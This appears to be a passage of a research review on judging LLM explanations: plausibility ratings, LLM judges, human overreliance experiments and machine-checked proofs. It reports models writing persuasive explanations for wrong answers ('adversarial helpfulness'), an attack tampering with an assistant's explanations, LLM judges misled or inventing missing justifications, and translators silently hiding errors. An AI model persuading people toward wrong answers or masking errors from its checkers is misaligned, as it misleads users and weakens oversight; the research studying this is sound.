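A model that takes a shortcut to its answer may still write a correct explanation, because it can read both sentences when it writes. Camburu and colleagues trained a model to write explanations from the second sentence alone, and only about 7 in 100 were correct, although a similar model got 66 of the same 100 labels right. But the explanation model failed partly because it never saw the first sentence.

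Plausibility ratings may also miss changes in how an explanation relates to the model. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training meant to make the words that influence a model's explanation more similar to those that influence its answer. Three graduate students rated the explanations' plausibility at an average of 2.92 out of 3 before the training and 2.88 after it. The study was small and only meant to check that the explanations remained readable, and the scores had almost no room to rise. The paper also notes that human raters can't see the internal signals that faithfulness depends on.

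A convincing explanation isn't even strong evidence that the answer is right. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against correct and incorrect answers to 100 everyday questions, half of them from CommonsenseQA. People then rated the answers' plausibility from 1 to 5. On the CommonsenseQA questions, arguments for a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.45 points, and arguments against it lowered the rating by the same amount. Arguments against the correct answer lowered its rating by 1.08 points. Since GPT-4o could argue either side persuasively, readers learn little about which answer is right from a good argument for one of them.

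### Who rates, and against which explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise plausibility ratings for not accounting for the rater's expertise. Someone without medical training may be impressed by technical terms in an explanation of a diagnosis, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. An average rating is hard to interpret unless researchers report who the raters were and what they knew.

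They also object that comparing an explanation with a single human one treats valid alternatives as mistakes. People who judge whether a post is hate speech may reach different verdicts, or the same verdict for different reasons, depending on their backgrounds and values. *LiTEx* (2025) shows that, for sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, people who agree on a label can explain it differently, even when they highlight the same words.

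Results from e-SNLI show that comparing a model's explanations with human ones can be a poor test of whether they are correct. Camburu and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared words and phrases, to compare one worker's explanation with two others for the same pair of sentences. The average score was only 22.5. A model's explanations scored 22.4 against the same two references, so by this measure they were about as good as a person's. But when the team checked the model's explanations for 80 pairs it had labelled correctly, they judged only 35% of the explanations correct.

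Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accepting several valid explanations and choosing raters with suitable expertise. This would make plausibility scores more accurate, but the scores still wouldn't measure faithfulness.

### Language models as raters

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's text. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of models that make predictions from tables of data. They also asked 48 people to rate some of these explanations on eight qualities, including clarity and faithfulness. The average human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a correlation of 0.69 across four text explanations and all eight qualities. Some of this correlation could come from people and GPT-5.4 both tending to rate one quality, such as clarity, higher than another, regardless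 of the explanation.

Fleischhauer and colleagues then compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings with a test that removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. The correlation was −0.13, so explanations that did better on the test did not tend to get higher ratings. The ratings correlated much more strongly, between 0.66 and 0.75, with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input. The prompt named the method behind each explanation, so GPT-5.4 may have relied partly on the methods' reputations.

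Other studies find that agreement with people depends on the task:

- *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared LLM judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. They agreed well about whether an explanation identified causes and suggested useful actions, but less about whether it was brief enough.
- *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between LLM judges and a legal expert about highlighted passages in 30 court documents. The sample was too small for a reliable estimate, and the judges often contradicted one another.
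- *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no statistically significant correlation between three LLM judges and a user study. On trustworthiness, two of the judges agreed closely, but the third's ratings were unrelated to theirs.

An LLM judge that agrees closely with human raters may be a cheap substitute for them in rating plausibility. But the human raters couldn't observe the model's reasons either, so agreement with them is not evidence that the judge can detect unfaithful explanations.

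LLM judges can do much better when they can work out the answer from the material they are given. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges read a case in which a request had been denied, together with an explanation, and rated whether changing the facts it named would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna had an AUROC of 0.97, so it would rank a random explanation whose changes would work above a random one whose changes would not 97% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B had an AUROC of only 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-6 Luna did worse with a less specific question, and its AUROC was 0.89 when it rated only the overall quality of an explanation.

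Plausible text can also mislead LLM judges about the answer itself. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone but only 29.7% of the same answers shown with a short explanation. They also rejected fewer correct answers, and their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones did not clearly change, so the explanations mostly made them more willing to accept any answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions in the main test and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

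### Uses of plausibility data

Human explanations are useful for studying how people justify their judgements. *LiTEx* uses them to classify the kinds of reasoning people give for the same label, which the labels alone would not show.

Explanation datasets can also help models write better explanations. Camburu and colleagues first trained a model that chose a label and then explained it, and 35% of its explanations were correct. When they trained a model to write the explanation first and infer the label from it, 64% of the explanations were correct, though label accuracy fell from 84% to 82%. Rajani and colleagues trained a language model on CoS-E and gave its explanations to a second model that answered the questions. This raised accuracy on the development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, despite the noise in the human examples.

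Developers can also use ratings to find and correct illogical explanations. A reader can tell, without access to the model, that an explanation contradicts the question, repeats the answer or supports a different option, as the baseball in XplainLLM's "clean room" explanation did.

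## Trust: what explanations do to the people who read them

People take a risk only when they act on a model's answer, for example by choosing the treatment it recommends, and not when they rate its explanation highly. To find out whether explanations lead people to trust models for good reasons, researchers therefore have to study what readers decide and whether the answers they accept are right.

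### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, which is whatever a person expects a model to do, such as answer correctly or treat applicants of different races equally. A model is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping the contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. Trust and trustworthiness can therefore exist without each other.

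A user's trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. For example, a company might give an accurate model a polished interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface has unwarranted trust, even though the model is accurate. If the model became less accurate, this user would still trust it.

Researchers can test how much of people's trust in a model is warranted by measuring that trust, changing how good the model is, and measuring the trust again. The more the trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

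Reliance is a behaviour, and in most of the experiments below it means accepting a model's answer or giving the same answer oneself. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers.

An explanation can support warranted trust without improving the model. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time overall but does better on some kinds of input. If the model scored credit, an explanation that revealed this pattern would show a loan officer which scores to use. It should also make the officer distrust the other scores, and this warranted distrust would be just as useful.

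Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because someone who already knows the answer doesn't depend on the model. Jacovi and colleagues count commonsense question answering as a task with too little at stake, so by their standard XplainLLM's trust ratings are not evidence of trust.

### When more acceptance means more errors

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Without explanations, its users accept 80% of the right answers (560) and 40% of the wrong ones (120), so about 18% of the answers they accept are wrong.

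The developer then adds explanations. Users now accept 630 of the 700 right answers (90%) and 195 of the 300 wrong ones (65%). They accept far more answers than before, and a survey would probably find that they trust the model more, but about 24% of the answers they now accept are wrong.

In general, if the model's accuracy is p, and users accept a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, then

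share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)w / (pr + (1 − p)w)

This share depends on the ratio of w to r. In the example, acceptance of right answers grew by one-eighth, from 80% to 90%. If acceptance of wrong answers had also grown by one-eighth, from 40% to 45%, the share would have stayed the same. Explanations would have improved the share only if w had stayed below 45%.

The number of correct judgements, meaning right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, barely changes in this example. It falls from 740 to 735, because users accept 70 more right answers but also 75 more wrong ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In medicine, accepting a wrong diagnosis may do much more harm than double-checking a right one.

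### Experiments with explanations of right and wrong answers

In an early experiment on this problem, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 crowdworkers checking factual claims. The crowdworkers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong, and Si and colleagues warned that explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages.

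*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, which was right on four of them. Theta's responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had ChatGPT argue for the right answer in some explanations and for the wrong answer in others.

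| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. When answers came without sources, adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so participants' accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. Kim and colleagues do not report the difference between the two increases as significant.

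Participants' opinions of the explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated explanations for right answers 5.52 on average and explanations for wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right, 71.4% of participants wanted to ask one after seeing the answer alone, but only 28.2% did after seeing an explanation.

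In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations were at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Across its experiments, 301 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, the readers' estimates were only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful, but their ordinary explanations conveyed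 little of it to readers.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Across all three models, readers' judgments had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the third version.

Persuasiveness may not make much difference to decisions either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied somewhat more on predictions explained with a story. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people who saw only the predictions, however persuasive the story was.

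### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) call it "adversarial helpfulness" when an explanation makes a wrong answer look correct. They found that such explanations affected both people and language models acting as judges.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, treat this as a security problem. An attacker who can't change a model's answer might still change how the explanation presents it, for instance by tampering with the software between a financial assistant and its users. The over 200 participants in their study reported nearly the same trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones. They were most vulnerable on harder tasks and on questions in fact-heavy fields such as medicine. Most said they had based their trust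 on the explanation rather than on the facts or the AI system.

In the plausibility ratings collected by Palta and colleagues, GPT-4o's supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible but lowered the average rating of correct answers to CommonsenseQA questions by 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers may infer that it is at most plausible.

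Together, these effects narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Correct CommonsenseQA answers scored on average 1.94 points higher than wrong ones without any argument, and 1.05 points higher when each answer came with an argument in its favour. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the groups of raters may account for part of the change.

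### Visible reasoning

Some products show users the model's chain of thought, often as a summary. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps. They gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

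The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the full reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
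|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgement. Their figures do not fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. They judged correctly 60.4% of the time, the same as people who saw two-sided arguments. People who saw only the answer judged correctly 53.8% of the time, and the answers they accepted included the highest share of wrong ones. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but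 acceptance of right answers rose more.

Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The study provides stronger evidence that explanations can change what people accept than it does about which kind works best.

The study also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on people's sense that they have understood. Participants rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though the one-sided arguments came from a model that had not produced the answers. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, although half of the answers in the study were wrong.

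### Conditions that reduced overreliance

Links to sources produced the clearest improvement in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. When answers had no explanations, adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Participants' overall accuracy was 44.5% with answers alone, 52.6% with sources added, and 51.5% with both sources and explanations. The links were real and mostly led to accurate information, which is not always true of links that language models provide.

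Sources may have helped partly because some people read them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. But people chose whether to click, and more careful participants may have clicked more often. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link.

Participants were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and each was about a different question, so differences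 between the questions may account for some of the gap. Readers also can't rely on contradictions as a warning, because a model can write a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

Results for opposing arguments are mixed. In the exam study, they lowered acceptance of wrong answers, but the difference could be due to chance. They seem to have done harm on everyday questions, where people can already recognise most correct answers. When raters in the study by Palta and colleagues saw arguments on both sides, the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong CommonsenseQA answers was 1.46 points, still smaller than the 1.94 points without any arguments. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people consulted a language model before judging answers, and some also saw arguments for both options. The researchers found no evidence that people who consulted the model were more accurate than the model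 alone. Opposing arguments may therefore help most when readers know little about the subject and would otherwise see only one side.

Another approach is to make the wording match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and readers were more confident in the answer when the wording was more confident. When the researchers selected only the cases where the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy.

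But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one. When people in these experiments rejected a model's answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing which answers to doubt is most useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

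### Whether trust follows accuracy

Most of these experiments compare right and wrong answers from one system. The test proposed by Jacovi and colleagues also requires researchers to change how good the system is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, but compared separate groups of people instead of measuring the same people twice.

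Undergraduates answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In an experiment with 420 participants, the model was right on the first four questions for some people and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had confidently answered correctly. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each question. Other groups saw only a one-line hint stating the model's answer.

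| Advice and feedback | Followed the wrong advice after four right answers | Followed it after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people's trust depended heavily on how accurate the model had been, as warranted trust requires. Without feedback, people trusted the less accurate model slightly more, but the gap was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment in the same paper used questions that people were unsure about. Without feedback, the model persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

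People had some ability to detect false arguments. On questions where participants had been very confident, the model persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. This was in their first conversation, before the model had a track record. When participants were unsure, the model was no more persuasive when right than when wrong.

The 67% in the table also shows that warranted trust can mislead people. These participants had good reason to trust a model that had been right four times in a row, and it then talked them out of a correct answer. Participants could question the model and hear more arguments in the conversations, so the results may not apply exactly to written explanations. But the conversations were much more persuasive than the bare hints, and without feedback the extra persuasion did not depend on whether trust in the model was warranted.

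### What a dataset would need to include

To support a claim about warranted trust, a dataset would need to include right and wrong answers, each with an explanation. It would also need to record what readers decided with and without the explanation, and whether each decision turned out well. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments of this kind, which compare people's decisions with a baseline and measure their confidence, time and workload.

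Researchers would have to assign readers at random to see an answer with or without its explanation, because someone who has already judged an answer can't judge it afresh after reading the explanation. The decisions should have consequences, such as the bonuses in the exam study. A record might show that a reader without medical training accepted a wrong diagnosis that came with an explanation and lost the bonus, while a similar reader who saw only the diagnosis rejected it.

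The dataset should also record readers' prior knowledge. In the exam study, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with the full reasoning. Those who said they already knew the solution judged 80.0% correctly without an explanation and 63.6% with the full reasoning, though this group was small. The dataset could also record which step readers mark as the point where an explanation goes wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) includes this measure, which would distinguish readers who had found an error from those who were only suspicious.

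To show that the model's quality caused the trust, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a more or less accurate version of the model. They should report separately how often readers accept right answers and wrong answers. The models in the experiments by Kim and Palod and their colleagues were right only half the time. With separate rates, a developer could use the formula above to estimate what share of accepted answers would be wrong if a model were right 95% of the time. The estimate would assume that readers accept the better model's right and wrong answers at the rates measured in the experiment, which the developer would have to check.

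## Checking the answer itself

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people answered more questions correctly when the model gave links to sources than when it gave explanations. Readers can use a source to verify an answer, which means checking it without relying on the model's word. They can also use an explanation this way if it contains an argument they can check for themselves.

Suppose a model answers that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 90² − 7², which is 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. The model may have memorized the factors from its training text and never used the squares. The explanation would then be wrong about how the model reached its answer, but it would still prove that the answer is right.

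Multiplying the factors can confirm that 8,051 is not prime, but a failed check does not show that the answer is wrong. If the model had written 83 × 93, the multiplication would have exposed a mistake in the argument, even though 8,051 is not prime.

### When explanations help people decide

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify a system's recommendation. Its standard for success is "complementary performance", in which a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone.

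One of their examples is a maze. A system reports that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to agree. With only a "yes", the person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system also highlights a path, the person can quickly trace it to the exit, and only has to solve the mazes where the path fails. Together they can then do better than either would alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person.

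Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is fast. For example, it can be very hard to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

They also list 29 earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the system's answer, and the person and system together did not outperform both the person alone and the system alone. Most of these explanations showed which features had influenced the system. In five others, which involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, the explanations did allow verification and the pair did better than either alone. In the remaining three, the pair also did better than either alone, but it did so even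 when people saw only the system's recommendation and confidence, without an explanation.

The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the studies' results had been published. The tasks also differed. In several of the unsuccessful experiments, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, which is much harder to verify than the solution to a maze, whatever the explanation. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the tasks.

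An explanation that doesn't verify the answer can still sometimes help by revealing bad reasoning. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this but expect it to be rare, because systems often make mistakes for believable reasons. A system can also be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who rejects its diagnosis may be rejecting a correct one. Whether or not the rejected diagnosis was correct, the doctor still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

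The theory also applies only to single decisions. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a system, or help users learn over time when it tends to fail. For a single decision, they consider faithfulness less important than whether the reader can check the answer.

### Datasets of checkable arguments

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) introduced a form of explanation that readers can check against a Wikipedia passage. For a question about how many seats the University of Michigan's stadium has, the explanation picks out the sentence "Its official capacity is 107,601" and links "its" to the stadium. The answer then follows from the general pattern that if the official capacity of X is some number, X has that many seats. A reader can check the sentence, the link and the pattern separately.

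Three of the researchers labelled 8,991 questions in this way. They found no correct short answer in the passage for about 10% of the questions, although earlier annotators had marked one. Another 23% of the remaining questions did not fit the format, typically because the answer depended on more than one sentence.

The team then asked 354 untrained people to judge 100 answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the passage and the answer caught about 45% of the wrong answers. The share rose to 47.1% when the supporting sentence was also highlighted and 49.7% with the full explanation. All three groups recognised more than 90% of the right answers. The improvement from the full explanation was probably not due to chance, but people who saw it still missed about half of the wrong answers, even though they knew the system was wrong about half the time.

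Lamm and colleagues wrote these explanations by hand to imitate a hypothetical model that reasons in this way. The model that gave the wrong answers didn't produce them. This supports the idea that an explanation can help people find errors even if it doesn't record how the answer was produced. The experiment doesn't show that a real model would write explanations this useful.

Longer arguments need a check at every step. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 chains of thought that three language models wrote in answer to 704 questions. Annotators marked whether each of the 3,360 steps states a fact, draws a conclusion from earlier steps, or does both. They compared each fact with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and judged whether each conclusion followed. In one example, a model gives the population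 of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows from the two figures, but the figure for Texas is wrong.

Five annotators judged each answer and explained their choices, and a group of thirteen made most of the judgments. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers moved the 18% of answers with the most disagreement into a separate set. In the main set, 87.5% of the conclusions followed from earlier steps, but the Wikipedia paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of the factual steps.

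An unsupported step may still be true. Jacovi and colleagues investigated 40 unsupported steps and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For 13 of the true steps, the paragraphs were relevant, but a reader needed further knowledge to confirm the step. *GRACE* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving the model the documents before it reasons, so annotators check each step against the same text the model had.

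In mathematics, a reader can check a step without looking anything up. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by 12 models and asked experts with doctoral-level training to mark the first wrong step in each, if there was one. The team asked only for the first error because later steps are hard to classify. If a model miscalculates x as 2 instead of 3, its next steps may follow correctly from the wrong value. At least three experts judged each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of them because the experts could not agree.

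Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% for school problems and 51.8% for problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, contained a wrong step. The models are now old, so these rates don't describe current ones, but they show that you can't check an argument with an answer key. When a question has no answer key, the argument may be all a reader has to judge the answer by, and for a proof, the argument is itself the output.

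### How well models check arguments

These datasets contain verdicts on arguments that models have already written. Someone with a new argument still has to check it or find a tool that can. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the related point that displaying a model's reasoning helps only if something checks each step. Researchers can use the datasets to measure how often a checking tool is wrong.

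The first results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, the best model on REVEAL scored 76.4 out of 100 at judging whole chains when it checked each step separately, and 61.9 when it judged the chain all at once. On ProcessBench, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, averaged 87.9.

More recent research uses harder arguments. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could check proofs for Olympiad problems. Averaged over valid and invalid proofs, their accuracy ranged from about 77% to 88%. Accuracy also depended on the prompt, and one prompt lowered GPT-5.2's by 27.3 points.

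Some of the mistakes resembled overly lenient grading. One model repeated a faulty inference and approved it. In another case, it identified a missing justification in a proof, invented one and accepted the proof. Naik and colleagues used this tendency in a prompt that asks the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. Combining several such prompts improved the accuracy of smaller models by up to 9.1 points.

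University-level proofs are even harder to check. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 proofs written by models, then asked 11 models whether each proof was valid and why. Another model graded their reasons against the experts' notes, and its grades agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for good reasons |
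|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

If half of a set of such proofs were valid, about 25% of the proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted would be invalid, as would about 39% of those that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted. The last column shows that models often reject a bad proof without finding what is wrong with it. However, Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an earlier checker had been inconsistent, so the models would probably do better on a typical set. The team also trained its own checker, which accepts a proof only if eight separate attempts find no fault. It scored 82.1 out of 100 on a different set of proofs, well above GPT-5.5.

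Newer models can do much better when they have evidence to examine, although the design of the checker matters as much as the model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares five designs for judging whether the work of AI agents met set criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best design had an F1 score of 0.96 and the worst had 0.52. The three designs that scored above 0.9 each processed at least 67 million tokens (words or word fragments) of input, while the two weakest processed 5 million or fewer. This suggests a checker needs to look at the work in detail, though the designs also differed in other ways.

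A reader who relies on any of these checkers has to trust the checker instead of the model that wrote the argument. This is an improvement if someone has measured the checker's error rate on similar arguments.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant such as Lean reduces the need for trust much further. Mathematicians write a theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Unlike a language model, the kernel cannot fill in a missing justification.

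The most famous example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The conjecture is that every zero of the zeta function, ζ(s), either is a negative even integer or has real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no human-readable paper and that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

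A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Their certification rests on four checks:

- **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
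- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including independent ones written in different programming languages. Two of them come with a formal proof, which relies on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

These checks establish the theorem without requiring anyone to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. But they don't show how Claude found the proof. The search took months of expert-guided work, which the finished code doesn't record. As Torres points out, the checks don't explain the proof either. Mathematicians may eventually understand its ideas and teach why the hypothesis is true, but they still wouldn't know what led Claude to those ideas.

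### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it well before the proof appeared. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not have made the problem easier by choosing a convenient version of it.

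Checking a chain of thought in Lean requires a separate formal statement for each step. Researchers use language models to write these statements, and usually nobody examines each one. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well eight such systems preserve the meaning of a step, including when the step is wrong.

Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from ProcessBench solutions that experts had found free of errors, and had a language model alter each one to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate program tried to prove or disprove each translation. If the translation of an invalid step is provable, the system has hidden the error, which they call "silent correction".

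In one example, the premise is 3^x = 5, and the researchers made a correct step false by changing the number 45 to 51. A system called Kimina then translated x as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of a real number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so Lean would accept a proof of the resulting statement. A reader who saw only that verdict would think the faulty step was correct.

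The researchers combined the detectable failures into a minimum rate of mistranslation:

minimum rate = ½ × (valid steps that became false) + ½ × (invalid steps that became provable) + (steps with no usable translation)

Each term is a share of the relevant steps. If 4% of valid steps became false, 30% of invalid steps became provable and 5% of all translations failed, the minimum would be 4%/2 + 30%/2 + 5% = 22%. The true rate could be higher because the proving program may miss some failures. The test also can't detect a translation that has the right truth value but the wrong meaning. For example, a system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

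All four systems trained specially for translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, did so most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training systems to produce provable statements encourages this. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected far fewer errors.

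Other kinds of reasoning may be harder to formalise. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses logic solvers to check a model's steps and has the model rewrite those that fail. For GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, this raised the share of verifiable steps from 21.5% to only 46.6%.

### Answers that are hard to check

Some answers cannot be checked when they are given, such as a prediction that a borrower will repay a loan next year. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers with identical applications, one who repays and one who defaults. The same explanation would fit both, so it could not show which prediction was right.

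Commonsense questions, such as those in XplainLLM, have the opposite problem. Most readers can check the answer without an explanation.

An argument can leave out the decisive evidence even when every step is true. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. A system labels the review positive and highlights the praise. A reader who checks the highlighted passages will find that they are all in the review and support the label, even though the label is wrong.

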